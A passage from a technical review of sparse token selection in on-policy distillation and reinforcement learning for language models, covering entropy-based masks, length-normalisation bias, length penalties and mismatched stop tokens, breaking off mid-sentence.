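Entropy also moved in opposite directions, tending to rise under the highest-score rule and fall under the lowest-score rule. A choice between two tokens shows why. If their probabilities are 0.97 and 0.03, the entropy is 0.135. Raising the unlikely token's logit by 1 increases the entropy to 0.273, while lowering it by 1 reduces the entropy to 0.062. The fall also resembles the squeezing effect, in which penalising an unlikely token moves probability to the most likely one.

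Liu and colleagues saw no clear pattern in response length, which holds for the six masks as a group but not for the highest-score rule. In all five pairs with an instruction-tuned teacher, students trained with this rule gave correct responses about twice as long as those from full training. Their correct responses averaged 15,294 tokens in the pair above, while the teacher's own averaged 5,110. Accuracy was similar, so the extra length is unlikely to come from solving harder problems. In the four pairs with GRPO teachers, the rule produced longer correct responses than full training in some pairs and shorter ones in others.

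The selected tokens may explain some of the responses' length. Liu and colleagues examined the first 20 training steps with the two-token mask, using the 1.7B student and the 4B-Instruct teacher. High-scoring tokens included digits, ordinary words, the openings of formulas, and words that redirect the reasoning, such as "Wait", "But" and "Actually". Most low-scoring tokens were correct text that the teacher would have written differently. Only a small fraction were errors, such as giving 272 as the least common multiple of 15 and 16. The heaviest penalties therefore fell mainly on wording and notation. Some fell on the stop token right after the boxed answer, and penalising that token while rewarding "Wait" would tend to lengthen responses. Chinese words appeared in both groups, so training could have pushed the language of the reasoning either way.

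Liu and colleagues reported no evident training collapse in the Qwen3 runs, even though they used neither a KL penalty towards a reference model nor an entropy bonus. But the runs were short, at about 135 batches for the larger students and twice that for the 1.7B ones. The paper and its appendix contain no measure of fluency, coherence, repetition or legibility. A student that solved the same problems in twice as many tokens, half of them pointless, would have the same accuracy as one that wrote clearly.

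### How far an update spreads

A related experiment, which trained on a much larger share of the tokens, provides evidence that training on one part of a response changes the probabilities in another. In *Rethinking Supervision Scaling in On-Policy Distillation*, Yao, Dou and Liu (2026) sampled 64 responses to a single mathematics problem from a 1.5B student and kept the text fixed. They selected the responses with at least 4,096 tokens, divided the first 4,096 into four equal blocks, and trained on one block for 250 updates. Then they measured the average gap between the student's and teacher's log-probabilities in every block.

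The gap in the trained block shrank by about 92%. In the other blocks it shrank by 46.5% to 70.4%, although none of their tokens contributed to the loss. Training on the last block reduced the gap in the first by 54.2%. Since the text stayed the same, changed context cannot explain the smaller gaps in the untrained blocks, and the remaining explanation is that all blocks share the same weights.

This setup favours a large spread to untrained text because all four blocks come from solutions to the same problem, and so share notation and vocabulary, and because the trained quarter contains both rewards and penalties. The model moved towards the teacher on the untrained text as well as the trained text, as in Liu and colleagues' experiment with a random token. If a mask selected only rewards, its effects could spread just as widely but move the model in another direction.

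The spread also limits how much the student can learn from additional tokens. In a second experiment on the frozen responses, Yao and colleagues found that training on more than the first 1,024 tokens added little accuracy. They then developed a method that sets a random length limit for each batch, usually a short one, and trains on everything the student writes up to that limit. This gave slightly higher accuracy in mathematics with about 45% of the usual compute per update. Unlike a mask, the limit also avoids generating the text past it.

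### Code, Llama and reinforcement learning

Liu and colleagues repeated the sparse distillation on programming problems with two Qwen3 pairs. Training on one random token per response again improved the student substantially. The two-token and both-tails masks did best, and they beat training on every token when the student had many attempts. Each of the two test sets contained only 50 problems.

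The results were weaker outside the Qwen3 family. When Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct taught the smaller Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the lowest-score and both-tails masks roughly matched training on every token, which brought a smaller gain than with Qwen3. The other four masks did not improve the student. Liu and colleagues left out Gemma 3, Gemma 4 and Mistral 3 because students from those families did not improve even when trained on every token. They suggest that these students may have needed supervised fine-tuning first. The evidence that sparse distillation is stable therefore comes only from models that training on every token also improved.

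They also tried the masks with PPO and an outcome reward. PPO's advantages compare that reward with the value network's estimates, so the highest advantage in a correct response is where the estimate was lowest, and the lowest advantage in a wrong response is where the estimate was highest.

The outcome depended on the software version. With version 0.8.0 of the training library verl, ordinary PPO failed to improve Qwen3-4B-Base, while the one-random, lowest, highest and both-tails masks all improved it. With a development build of version 0.9.0 and the same settings, ordinary PPO worked. The four masks still improved the model, but the resulting models were less likely to answer correctly on a single attempt than the one trained with ordinary PPO. Liu and colleagues present the first result as a case where sparse training works and dense training fails. But changing the library version was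 enough to make dense training work, so that result is stronger evidence about version 0.8.0 than about sparsity.

In preliminary tests with GRPO and REINFORCE, a simpler reinforcement learning method, extremely sparse training did not improve the model. Both methods give every token in a response the same advantage, so the highest- and lowest-score rules cannot single out a token. One-token training therefore seems to work only when each token has its own informative score, which a reward for the final answer does not provide by itself.

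### Keeping a larger share of the tokens

Other work from 2026 trained on a larger share of the tokens, a tenth or more. Xu and colleagues sampled tokens with probability proportional to the student's entropy. Training on half the tokens usually matched or beat training on all of them, but smaller shares often did worse. With a Qwen3-4B student, accuracy on MATH-500, a set of 500 mathematics problems, was 76.7% with all tokens, 78.6% with half, 74.1% with a fifth and 70.8% with a tenth. A Llama student, however, scored 72.5% with a tenth of the tokens and 71.0% with all of them.

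Entropy misses tokens on which the student is confident and the teacher disagrees. When Xu and colleagues trained the Qwen3 student only on tokens of that kind, fewer than a tenth of the total, accuracy was 76.1%. They then combined the two properties in one score,

$$s_t = \hat{h}_t + \hat{\delta}_t - \hat{h}_t\hat{\delta}_t$$

where $\hat{h}_t$ is the student's entropy and $\hat{\delta}_t$ its divergence from the teacher, both rescaled to lie between 0 and 1. The score is high if either one is. The top half of tokens by this score gave 79.1% and the bottom half 72.3%. In a travel-planning task, the confident but disputed tokens did best, perhaps because one wrong booking can spoil a whole plan.

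Training on a moderate random share of the tokens looks roughly harmless, but not clearly better than training on all of them. Zhao, Xin and colleagues (2026), in *DIAL-OPD*, trained a 0.6B student with a 4B teacher and found that random subsets of 40% to 90% of the tokens all beat the full set on MATH-500. The best result was 38.4% with 80% of the tokens, compared with 30.2% with all of them. They attribute this to the student's limited capacity, and the gain was much smaller with a 4B student. The gain also did not carry over to their main evaluation of seven benchmarks, where the 0.6B student's mean accuracy was 17.5% with a random 40% of the tokens and 19.4% with full training. At 20% the mean fell to 9.4%, and responses to grade-school problems averaged 1,880 tokens instead of 506.

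Zhao and colleagues also found a weakness in selecting by score. A token with probability 0.08 under the student and 0.8 under the teacher has a score of 2.3. So does a token with probabilities of 0.0001 and 0.001, even though neither model would normally write it. When they kept the 10% of tokens with the largest scores, positive or negative, about a fifth had a probability of at most 1% under both models. These tokens accounted for half of the total score. Replacing them with other high-scoring tokens raised accuracy from 25.6% to 38.4%. Their selection method ranks tokens by

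$$|r_t|^{1-\beta}\,|q_t - p_t|^{\beta}$$

where $r_t$ is the score, $p_t$ and $q_t$ are the student's and teacher's probabilities, and $\beta$ sets how much the absolute gap counts. The gap is 0.72 for the first token in the example and 0.0009 for the second. With $\beta = 1$ and 40% of the tokens, mean accuracy across the seven benchmarks was 24.7%.

This weakness could affect the unchecked text under Liu and colleagues' highest-score rule. A token with probabilities of 0.00001 and 0.001 scores 4.6, so the rule would pick it over the token at 0.08 and 0.8, and the update would promote a word to which both models give a very low probability. Many such updates could make the writing stranger. Liu and colleagues describe the high-scoring tokens they inspected as mostly meaningful, which suggests that such cases were uncommon, at least early in training.

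The strongest evidence against random placement comes from a study that still updated every token. In *Who Teaches Which Token?*, Xu and Zhang (2026) trained 4B and 8B students on science questions with GRPO on all tokens, and added penalties from specialist teachers at selected positions. A specialist's penalties applied only if its answer met a marking criterion that the student's had failed. Its mask covered the 10% of tokens it found least likely, plus their immediate neighbours. The 4B student averaged 55.0% on scientific reasoning with this mask, 53.0% with GRPO alone, and 48.7% with a random mask of equal coverage, the lowest score of any variant they tried. The gap between the two masks was wider on chemistry and medical questions, where the specialist mask gave 59.3% and the random mask 47.2%.

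The form of the penalty may account for some of that damage. Its size is $e^{\Delta} - \Delta - 1$, where $\Delta$ is the usual teacher-minus-student score. This is never negative, so the method penalises tokens to which the teacher assigns a higher probability than the student does, as well as those to which it assigns a lower one. The penalty is 1.1 at $\Delta = -2$ and 4.4 at $\Delta = 2$. The intended mask mostly avoids positive $\Delta$ by selecting tokens to which the teacher assigns a low probability, but a random mask does not. Liu and colleagues' random tokens kept the correct sign, and training on them helped. Xu and Zhang warn that using their penalties without the GRPO reward can speed up entropy collapse.

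They also measured where the student changed. After training, the log-probability of tokens that the starting model had written fell by an average of 0.186 where the teacher disagreed (a drop in probability of about 17%) and 0.039 at random positions (about 4%). The student therefore changed more where the teacher intervened, but it also changed elsewhere. GRPO must have caused some of the change elsewhere, because it was training every token.

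### Collapse when every token is trained

Distillation can be unstable even when it trains on every token. In *SAVOR*, Zheng, Li and colleagues (2026) distilled a 30B teacher into Qwen3-1.7B-Base for 300 steps, checking and training on every token. The student's mean entropy fell from 1.24 to a low of 0.13, which is like going from 3.5 equally likely tokens to 1.1. Accuracy across five mathematics benchmarks peaked at 11.3% at step 150 and ended at 10.5%.

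Zheng and colleagues blame the very large penalties that tokens receive when the teacher assigns them extremely low probability. They also ran an existing method that replaces the teacher with a mixture of 30% teacher and 70% student, so that no token's score can fall below log(0.7), or −0.36. That run had a mean entropy of 0.64 and a final accuracy of 15.4%. With a mixture adjusted for each batch and up to three passes over the same responses, accuracy reached 19.4% and mean entropy stayed between 0.56 and 0.62.

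The lowest-score rule trains on the same kind of token that Zheng and colleagues blame for the collapse. Entropy fell under this rule too, but Liu and colleagues saw no collapse. One possible reason is that they paired their base models with 4B teachers derived from the same family of base models, whereas Zheng and colleagues used a much larger, instruction-tuned teacher. Zheng and colleagues saw the collapse in a single run with one pair of models, so it cannot show how common the problem is. It does show that a fall in entropy during sparse training may not be due to the mask. Checking whether the mask is responsible requires a full-coverage run with the same models.

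## Reinforcement learning on the most uncertain tokens only

GRPO with an outcome reward doesn't score each token separately, so researchers need another way to choose which tokens to train on. Wang and colleagues used entropy, training only on the fifth of tokens where the model was least certain. The final answer is still the only part checked, so the mask changes only how many tokens are trained on.

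### The top-20% mask

Wang and colleagues started from DAPO, a variant of GRPO with no KL penalty towards a reference model. DAPO also skips questions the model always or never gets right, raises PPO's limit on probability increases from 20% to 28%, and averages the loss over all tokens in a batch, which removes one of GRPO's length biases. Responses can run to 20,480 tokens but lose part of their reward beyond 16,384.

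The mask adds one step. The trainer computes the entropy $H_{i,t}$ at each position $t$ of each response $i$ in a batch, finds the threshold $\tau$ that a fifth of all positions reach, and sets

$$m_{i,t} = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } H_{i,t} \ge \tau \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

Since there is neither a KL penalty nor an entropy bonus, no term in the objective holds the other 80% of tokens in place.

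The uncertainty threshold applies to a whole batch, so responses with more uncertain tokens supply more of the trained tokens. Suppose a batch contains two responses of 5,000 tokens each, one with 200 tokens above the threshold and the other with 1,800. Each would supply half of the trained tokens in ordinary training, but with the mask the second supplies 90%.

### Accuracy and length

Wang and colleagues trained three Qwen3 base models on DAPO-Math-17K, with and without the mask. The table gives averages over six mathematics benchmarks, with 16 responses per problem.

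| Base model | Accuracy, all tokens (%) | Accuracy, top 20% (%) | Change (points) | Length, all tokens | Length, top 20% | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 66.59 | 70.69 | +4.10 | 5,849 | 7,227 | +24% |
| Qwen3-14B | 61.40 | 64.39 | +2.99 | 4,752 | 7,628 | +61% |
| Qwen3-8B | 53.71 | 54.23 | +0.53 | 4,022 | 5,508 | +37% |

Responses became longer on every benchmark at every model size, but larger increases in length did not bring larger gains in accuracy. The 32B model gained the most accuracy, yet its responses grew by the smallest percentage. The 8B model's responses grew by about 37% with almost no gain in accuracy. On AMC 2023, they grew from 3,968 to 5,451 tokens while accuracy fell by 0.6 points.

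Llama-3.1-8B, after supervised fine-tuning on responses from a Qwen3 model, also produced longer responses and scored somewhat higher when trained with the mask. Wang and colleagues consider this result less convincing because both Llama runs scored very low on AIME 2024.

### Useful reasoning or drift

The 32B model provides some evidence that the extra text is useful. When Wang and colleagues raised the length limit to 29,696 tokens and continued training, its responses grew longer again and its accuracy on AIME 2024 rose from 63.5% to 68.1%, though some of that gain may come from the additional training. The masked 32B model also beat the fully trained one on programming problems, although both had trained only on mathematics, so the mask did not obviously improve one skill at the expense of the other.

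For the 8B model, average length is not enough to tell reasoning from drift, because a long response may contain more work or may just fail to end. Zhao, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *CreditFilter*, trained Qwen3-8B-Base with the mask's released script and recorded how the responses ended. They also added the top-20% rule to their own all-token setup, once with a threshold for the whole batch and once with a separate threshold for each response. These are their results on AIME 2024 after 400 steps:

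| Trained tokens | Accuracy (%) | Mean length | Hit the limit before answering (%) | Hit the limit after answering (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 25.9 | 5,361 | 4.6 | 11.6 |
| Top 20%, released script | 29.4 | 8,866 | 10.9 | 5.5 |
| Top 20% of the batch, all-token setup | 17.7 | 3,961 | 6.6 | 0.6 |
| Top 20% of each response, all-token setup | 31.4 | 10,972 | 25.5 | 4.8 |

The first two models had almost the same truncation rate, 16.2% and 16.4%, but for different reasons. When cut off, the fully trained model had usually given its answer and kept writing, while the model from the released script had usually not answered yet. The untrained model hit the limit before answering in 22.5% of its responses. Training with the released script therefore improved on the untrained model, but by less than training on all tokens did.

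The mask's effect on response length varies. With a single threshold for the whole batch, responses were longer than under full training in one setup and shorter in the other. The setups differ in several ways, including the optimiser settings, the grading of equivalent answers and the number of responses that share a threshold. Accuracy was highest with a separate threshold for each response, even though a quarter of the responses never reached an answer, a larger share than before training.

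Each row is a single run, and such runs vary widely. When Zhao and colleagues repeated all-token training with three orderings of the training problems, accuracy on MATH-500 had a standard deviation of 10.7 points. The 8B model's 0.53-point gain is far too small to interpret given that much variation, and repeated runs would give more reliable estimates of even the larger models' gains.

Zhao and colleagues suggest that the mask weakens the pressure to stop. The tokens that close the reasoning and box the answer usually have low entropy, so the mask drops them, and a correct response no longer directly reinforces the way it ended. Their own method keeps a small update on such tokens. It ranks the tokens in each response by entropy and gives each one the weight

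$$w(q) = \max\left(2^{-q/\lambda},\ \varepsilon\right)$$

where $q$ runs from near 0 for the most uncertain token to 1 for the most certain. In correct responses $\lambda$ is 0.10 and $\varepsilon$ is 0.1, so a token a tenth of the way down the ranking has half weight and one halfway down has a tenth. In wrong responses the weight has no minimum.

With these weights, 0.8% of responses on AIME 2025 hit the length limit before answering, compared with 13.4% when a hard top-20% cut replaced the weights and the other settings stayed the same. On AIME 2024, the figures were 4.0% and 10.2%. This supports the explanation, but the minimum weight accounts for only part of the difference. Without the minimum, the weights of confident tokens fall almost to zero, and the figures were 4.2% on AIME 2025 and 4.0% on AIME 2024.

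The softer weights also roughly doubled response length, and there is direct evidence that the extra text was useful. Zhao and colleagues cut the responses off at different lengths and graded what remained. At 4,000 tokens, their model scored 16.8% on AIME 2024 and the fully trained model scored 24.2%. At 8,000 tokens, their model reached 28.6%, while the fully trained model gained only 0.1 points. Giving the fully trained model more attempts did not bring it level either. A majority vote over three of its responses used about 13,700 tokens per problem and scored 26.4%, while a single response of about 9,100 tokens from Zhao and colleagues' model scored 33.8%.

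This makes it likely that some of the length added by the 80/20 mask is necessary reasoning too, since both methods concentrate training on uncertain tokens. But the responses could still be much longer than they need to be. None of these experiments tested whether removing passages changed the answer, or included readers' judgments of the text.

### Entropy and coverage

Wang and colleagues also trained on the most uncertain 10% and 50% of tokens. At all three model sizes, training on 20% kept average entropy higher than training on 10%, 50% or 100% until accuracy began to level off. Accuracy depended less on the fraction used. The 8B model did about equally well with 10%, 20% or 50% of the tokens, while the larger models did slightly worse with 10% and clearly worse with 100%.

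Training the 8B model on only the 80% of tokens with the lowest entropy produced much lower entropy and a substantial loss of accuracy, despite using four times as many tokens. Wang and colleagues conclude that uncertain tokens let the model explore different solutions, and that training on the others adds little or interferes. Entropy also collapsed, to 0.01, when Zhao and colleagues reversed their ranking so that the most confident tokens had the largest weights.

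Training on confident tokens can raise entropy as well as reduce it. *Diagnosing and Stabilizing RLVR Training through Entropy Dynamics* (2026) compares training on only "peak" tokens, which had a high probability when the model sampled them, with training on only "valley" tokens, which had a low one. Entropy rose and then reward collapsed in peak-only training, while valley-only training stayed stable. *A Gradient Perspective on RLVR Stability and Winner Advantage Policy Optimization* (2026) also reports a rapid collapse with peak tokens and attributes it mainly to penalising those tokens. Penalising a peak token moves a lot of probability to alternatives that were unlikely for good reason.

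The balance between rewards and penalties may therefore determine whether entropy rises or falls, because rewarding confident tokens concentrates probability on them and penalising them spreads it to other tokens. Training on confident tokens alone did badly whether entropy rose or fell.

### What the low-entropy tokens contribute

A decoding test, without training, gives some idea of what the other 80% of tokens do. Wang and colleagues had Qwen3-8B answer AIME problems at different temperatures, with one temperature for roughly the 20% of positions with the highest entropy and another for the rest. Temperature divides the model's scores before they are converted to probabilities, so a higher temperature makes unlikely tokens more likely.

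Lowering the temperature hurt accuracy more at the uncertain positions than at the others. Raising it worked much better at the uncertain positions than at the others, where it could make the model write nonsense.

Suppose the model chooses between two tokens, and the likelier one has a probability of 0.9987 at temperature 1. At temperature 2 this falls to 0.965, so the model picks the wrong token about once in 29 positions instead of once in 770. Most positions are like this, so the text soon contains broken words and miscopied numbers. If the two tokens are equally likely, the temperature makes no difference.

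Training can cause the same kind of damage. *Rethinking Entropy Regularization in Large Reasoning Models* (2025) describes a model trained with a strong bonus for entropy at every position. Its solutions were coherent before training and largely meaningless afterwards, with high entropy at nearly every token. The bonus directly pushed low-entropy tokens towards uncertainty, whereas the 80/20 mask puts no direct pressure on them. Both results suggest that fluency depends on the model staying nearly certain about these tokens, but neither tests whether it does so under the mask.

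### How far ordinary training changes the other tokens

Wang and colleagues took responses from a 14B model fully trained on all tokens and identified the 20% of positions with the highest entropy, first according to that model and then according to the base model. About 87% of the positions were the same, compared with 20% if the two sets had been unrelated. Entropy also changed much less at low-entropy positions than at high-entropy ones.

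In *Sparse but Critical*, Meng, Huang and colleagues (2026) compared Qwen2.5-32B with versions of it trained by reinforcement learning. The trained models wrote solutions to AIME problems, and at every position of that text the researchers compared the trained model's probabilities with the base model's. They used Jensen–Shannon divergence, a symmetric variant of KL divergence that ranges from 0 to 0.693. The divergence was close to zero at more than 83% of positions for a model trained with DAPO, and at more than 98% for SimpleRL, a model trained with tighter limits on each update. Supervised fine-tuning changed the probabilities at many more positions.

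They then tested how much the remaining positions matter by letting two models write a response together. In the forward test, the base model wrote the text, but the trained model supplied the next token wherever the two models differed by more than a threshold. The reverse test swapped their roles. The table gives the results on AIME 2024, counting only substitutions that changed the token.

| Trained model | Test | Tokens substituted per response | Share of tokens | Accuracy before and after (%) |
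|---|---|---|---|---|
| SimpleRL | Forward | 38 | 3.9% | 8.2 → above 25 |
| SimpleRL | Reverse | 29 | 5.0% | 25.5 → below 8.3 |
| DAPO | Forward | 280 | 7.8% | 8.2 → above 44 |
| DAPO | Reverse | 173 | 10.1% | 44.8 → below 8.5 |

In the forward tests, the base model wrote more than 90% of each response and still matched the trained model's accuracy. Accuracy changed gradually as the number of permitted substitutions rose, so no single token was decisive. In the reverse tests, most of the base model's tokens looked reasonable, and a human reader might have considered many of them interchangeable with the tokens they replaced.

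This is strong evidence that changed context can alter whole solutions. Comparing probabilities on fixed text can therefore miss a large change in what the model writes.

DAPO also changed some predictions that the base model had been confident about. Where the two models clearly differed, the trained model's first choice was usually among the base model's top three, but in about 5% of cases the base model had given it a probability below 0.01. Differences were largest near the start of a response and rose slightly again near the end, where the model formats its answer and stops.

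Verma (2026), in *Practical Lessons from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training*, reports an even stronger concentration. Qwen3-14B continued 32 mathematics prompts for 64 tokens each, always taking its most likely token. Verma compared each token's log-probability before and after 200 steps of reinforcement learning. The highest-entropy half of the tokens accounted for 99.8% of the total change, and the top tenth for 70.3%.

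The sample is only 2,048 tokens, all from the openings of texts that the untrained model wrote, so it cannot show whether the trained model repeats itself later in a text or fails to stop. The choice of measure also partly explains why the change is concentrated in uncertain tokens. The same push barely moves a nearly certain token, so the uncertain ones would account for nearly all of the change even if training pushed every token equally hard.

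A model can also be harmed even if it changes little on confident tokens. The checkpoint in this measurement fell from 45.8% to 22.2% on AIME problems in Qwen3's thinking mode, in which the model reasons at length before it answers. Verma did not test whether training on the high-entropy tokens alone would have produced the same changes.

### Why a mask may behave differently

All these comparisons come from models trained on every token. In those runs, low-entropy tokens may have changed little because there was little pressure on them to change, in which case they should also change little under a mask. But their own gradients may have helped keep them stable. Updates to uncertain tokens affect confident ones through shared weights, and in ordinary training, if a confident token's probability starts to fall, the next batch can correct it. A mask removes that correction but leaves the effects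 of shared weights. The weaker pressure to stop in the runs by Zhao and colleagues suggests that direct updates matter for at least some low-entropy tokens.

In *UloRL*, Du, Liu and colleagues (2025) took correct responses and masked the tokens to which the model already gave a probability of at least 0.99. On Qwen3 models with 4, 8 and 30 billion parameters, entropy gradually fell when they trained on all tokens and kept rising when they used the mask. They consider the continuing rise harmful to stability.

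Dong and colleagues' mask removes rewards for confident tokens but keeps penalties for them. Suppose a confident token appears equally often in correct and wrong responses, with advantages of +1 and −1. The two cancel in ordinary training, but only the −1 remains if the mask drops the token from correct responses. The 80/20 mask removes both rewards and penalties for confident tokens, so its effect on them should be weaker. Their argument about uneven weights applies to both masks, since each selects tokens by a property related to how the update changes them.

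Du and colleagues solved the problem by applying their mask only to responses whose average entropy was below 0.2. Entropy then stayed near that target on all three models. The 30B model reached 82.8% on AIME 2025 with this rule, compared with 78.6% without masking. Another method, Archer, compares masking with training confident and uncertain tokens together. Du and colleagues' rule also usually keeps confident tokens in training when entropy is high enough, and drops them only when the model is becoming too certain.

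## Responses that grow longer, repeat themselves and do not stop

The top-20% mask may have lengthened responses because it excluded the tokens that end them from the update. Responses can also run on when the model is trained on every token. GRPO can penalise a long wrong answer less per token than a short one. In distillation, the teacher can suppress the token its student uses to stop, and the student can fall into loops to which the teacher assigns high probability. The GRPO results apply directly to sparse checking because the rewards were for the final answer. The distillation runs scored all or nearly all of the student's tokens, so their relevance to sparse checking is an inference.

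### Length normalisation in GRPO

GRPO averages over the tokens in each response, then over the $G$ responses in a group. Leaving aside PPO's limit, the update is

$$\frac{1}{G}\sum_{i=1}^{G}\frac{A_i}{|y_i|}\sum_{t=1}^{|y_i|}\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_{i,t}\mid x, y_{i,<t})$$

A wrong answer with an advantage of −1 therefore receives a penalty of 0.001 per token if it has 1,000 tokens and 0.0001 per token if it has 10,000. The total penalty is the same, but the per-token difference matters where two responses diverge. Suppose two wrong solutions are identical until the model writes either "So" or "Wait", with equal probability. The one with "So" ends at 1,000 tokens and the one with "Wait" at 10,000. The update pushes "So" down ten times as hard as "Wait". Since the probabilities must sum to one, "Wait" becomes more likely, even though it led to an equally wrong answer. Without the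 division by length, the two pushes would cancel.

For correct answers, the bias favors shorter responses, because they get more reinforcement per token. The net effect on average length depends on how often the model is right. *RL in Name Only?* (2025) reports that, in a related fine-tuning method, outputs were longer after training on both correct and incorrect responses than after training on correct ones alone, which is some evidence that wrong answers drive the lengthening.

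In *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (2025), Liu, Chen and colleagues identified this bias and proposed a correction, Dr. GRPO ("GRPO done right"). It divides every response's sum by the same constant, such as the maximum length, and no longer divides advantages by the group's standard deviation. They compared the two methods on Qwen2.5-1.5B, with a reward of 1 if the response contained the correct answer and 0 otherwise. Responses grew longer under both methods while the reward was rising. Under GRPO they kept growing after the reward levelled off, which Dr. GRPO largely prevented. Dr. GRPO also made wrong answers on the test problems substantially shorter, with similar accuracy.

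Some of the growth therefore has another cause and may be useful reasoning, but a rising length curve is weak evidence that a model has learned to think longer. Liu, Chen and colleagues also found that DeepSeek-R1-Zero wrote self-reflective phrases more often than its base model did, and that responses with these phrases were not necessarily more accurate.

The bias also appears in implementations of PPO. PPO's formula does not divide by response length, but all five open-source implementations that Liu, Chen and colleagues examined did. The researchers suspect that programmers carried the division over from pretraining, where it is harmless because every sequence fills the same fixed length. *λ-GRPO* (2025) notes that DAPO reduces the problem by averaging over the whole batch.

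A mask does not remove the bias. The two-token loss of Liu, Xu and colleagues also divides by response length. They did not compare it with a constant divisor, so it is unknown whether the division lengthened their students' responses.

### Penalties for length

Removing the bias alone does not make a model concise, so many developers add a penalty for length. The obvious penalty subtracts a little reward for every token, but it can teach a model to give short wrong answers.

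Suppose four responses to a hard problem are all wrong, with lengths of 500, 1,000, 4,000 and 8,000 tokens. A reward for correctness alone gives all four an advantage of zero. If the trainer subtracts 0.1 per 1,000 tokens, the rewards become −0.05, −0.10, −0.40 and −0.80. After GRPO subtracts the mean and divides by the standard deviation, the advantages are +0.96, +0.80, −0.21 and −1.55, which trains the model to give shorter wrong answers. Making the penalty ten times smaller would not help, because dividing by the standard deviation produces the same advantages.

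DAPO penalises only very long responses. With Wang and colleagues' settings, the penalty starts at 16,384 tokens and grows linearly to 1 at 20,480, so a response of 18,432 tokens loses 0.5. Wrong answers below the threshold score the same regardless of length, but beyond it shorter ones still score higher.

A simpler rule gives no reward to any response over a length limit. Short wrong answers get no reward either, but accuracy often still falls. In *DLER*, Liu, Dong and colleagues (2025) traced the drop to the training algorithm. Early in training, nearly half of their problems had no rewarded response in 16 attempts, mostly because all 16 were too long. The model therefore learned mainly from problems it could already solve within the length limit. PPO's limit on updates also removed words such as "Wait" and "Alternatively" from the gradient, which reduced exploration.

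They kept the simple rule but changed the rest of the training recipe. They normalised advantages across the whole batch and borrowed two parts of DAPO, its higher limit on probability increases and its filter, which removes problems the model always or never solves. With these changes, DeepSeek-R1-7B gave responses more than 70% shorter with no loss of accuracy. Without the filter, responses settled at about 2,000 tokens even though the limit was 4,000, which suggests that the model had learned to write shorter responses than the reward required.

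Zheng, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *HMPO*, reward brevity only when the answer is correct. If $n$ is the length of a response and $b$ is the median length of the correct responses in its group, the reward is

$$R = \begin{cases} \min\left(1,\ \cos\dfrac{\pi n}{2b} + 0.8\right) & \text{if the answer is correct and } n < b \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

If the median length of the correct responses in a group is 4,000 tokens, a correct response of 3,000 tokens gets a reward of 1, one of 3,900 gets 0.84, and one of 4,000 or more gets 0. A short wrong answer also gets 0, so the model gains nothing by failing quickly. However, roughly half of the correct responses get 0 too. If only one response in a group is correct, its own length is the median, so it gets 0. The hardest problems that the model can solve may therefore provide no training signal.

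Across five benchmarks, this reward cut the average response of a 9B model from 23,065 tokens to 12,447, while accuracy stayed at 82.8%. It shortened responses by 42% for a 35B model and 19% for a 122B model, and accuracy fell by at most 0.7 points. In one solution, most of the text removed was repeated checking of points the model had already settled. But the reward has no natural stopping point, because the median falls as the model improves. The 9B model's accuracy dropped sharply after about step 20, so Zheng, Chen and colleagues used the checkpoint from step 16.

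Adding the two parts of the reward instead of multiplying them lowered average accuracy to 80.8%. This comparison does not test the danger of short wrong answers, because wrong answers earned no length reward in either version.

A reward can contain an unintended length penalty. *Unlocking the Critic* (2026) describes training on a continuous score that tended to be lower for longer responses, even among correct ones. Training on the uncorrected score made responses 35.2% shorter. With three progressively stronger corrections for length, responses became 4.2% shorter, 12.8% longer and 33.6% longer, respectively. The direction of the change matched whatever relation between length and reward remained.

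### A teacher that stops with a different token

In distillation, the length of a response can depend on how the teacher scores a single token. Models from one family often have several stop tokens. A base model learns to end a document with an end-of-text token, while a post-trained model usually ends its reply with an end-of-turn token. *When EOS Tokens Disagree* (Yang, Yu and colleagues, 2026) found that this difference can destroy a student's ability to stop.

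One experiment distilled Qwen3-4B into Qwen3-1.7B-Base on mathematics problems, scoring every token the student wrote. Near the end of a response, the student initially gave its end-of-text token a probability of about 0.8 and the teacher's preferred end-of-turn token about $10^{-11}$. The teacher gave most of its stopping probability to the end-of-turn token. If it gave that token 0.99 and the end-of-text token 0.001, a student that stopped by writing the end-of-text token would receive an advantage of log(0.001/0.8), or −6.7, for that token, even though both models gave stopping a high probability.

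If the student ever wrote the end-of-turn token, that token's advantage would be about +25. But the student would write it only about once in 100 billion endings, and the whole run contained only 12,800 responses, so it did not learn to stop that way. Meanwhile, the probability of its own stop token fell from about 0.8 to near zero, and many responses ran to the limit of 7,168 tokens. Often the student had reached the correct answer early and then repeated itself until it hit the limit.

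Yang and colleagues tested four fixes. The advantages in the table apply to the student's end-of-text token, using the example probabilities.

| Fix | Advantage | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| None | −6.7 | Responses grow towards the limit |
| Accept both tokens as stops during generation | −6.7 | Almost none |
| Give the student's stop token all of the teacher's stopping probability | +0.21 | Length stays near the teacher's |
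| Treat all stop tokens as one action in both models | +0.21 | Length stays near the teacher's |
| Allow only one stop token, and give it all of the teacher's stopping probability | +0.21 | Length stays near the teacher's |

Accepting both tokens during generation fails because the student still almost never generates the end-of-turn token and the teacher still penalises the end-of-text token. The other three fixes change the comparison so that either token counts as stopping.

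Comparing the full vocabulary at each position might not help either, because the gradient is weighted by the student's own probabilities, and a probability of $10^{-11}$ leaves almost no gradient. Yang and colleagues did not test this.

The mismatch may not show up in the two models' settings. For example, the base and post-trained versions of Gemma 3 list the same two stop tokens but tend to use different ones. Treating all stop tokens as one action shortened responses in Gemma 3 and Llama 3.2 as well as in Qwen3, though the Llama student's responses were still much longer than its teacher's.

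Accuracy can also hide or exaggerate the failure, depending on where the grader looks for the answer. A grader that searches the whole response for a boxed answer may give full credit to a student that never stops, while one that checks only the last 300 characters may find only repeated text.

### What the stop-token fix leaves unsolved

The fix of treating the stop tokens as one action did not prevent failure in a run with K2-Horizon, a 7B model with public checkpoints from each stage of training. Yang and colleagues distilled the final model into its pretrained checkpoint for 400 steps. Without the fix, the student learned the teacher's stop token, because it already wrote that token often enough to receive positive scores. Later in training it lost that token too, and almost every response reached the length limit. With the fix, the same late failure occurred more gradually. Students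 that started from later checkpoints did not fail this way, but those runs lasted only 200 steps.

The late failure remains unexplained. For the milder growth that often occurs early in corrected runs, Yang and colleagues offer a partial explanation. On-policy distillation scores each token separately and ignores what follows from it. If a student continues when it should stop, it exposes itself to further disagreement with the teacher, but the token that continued the text bears none of that cost. An update that counted the whole remaining response would raise the stop token's score by an additional

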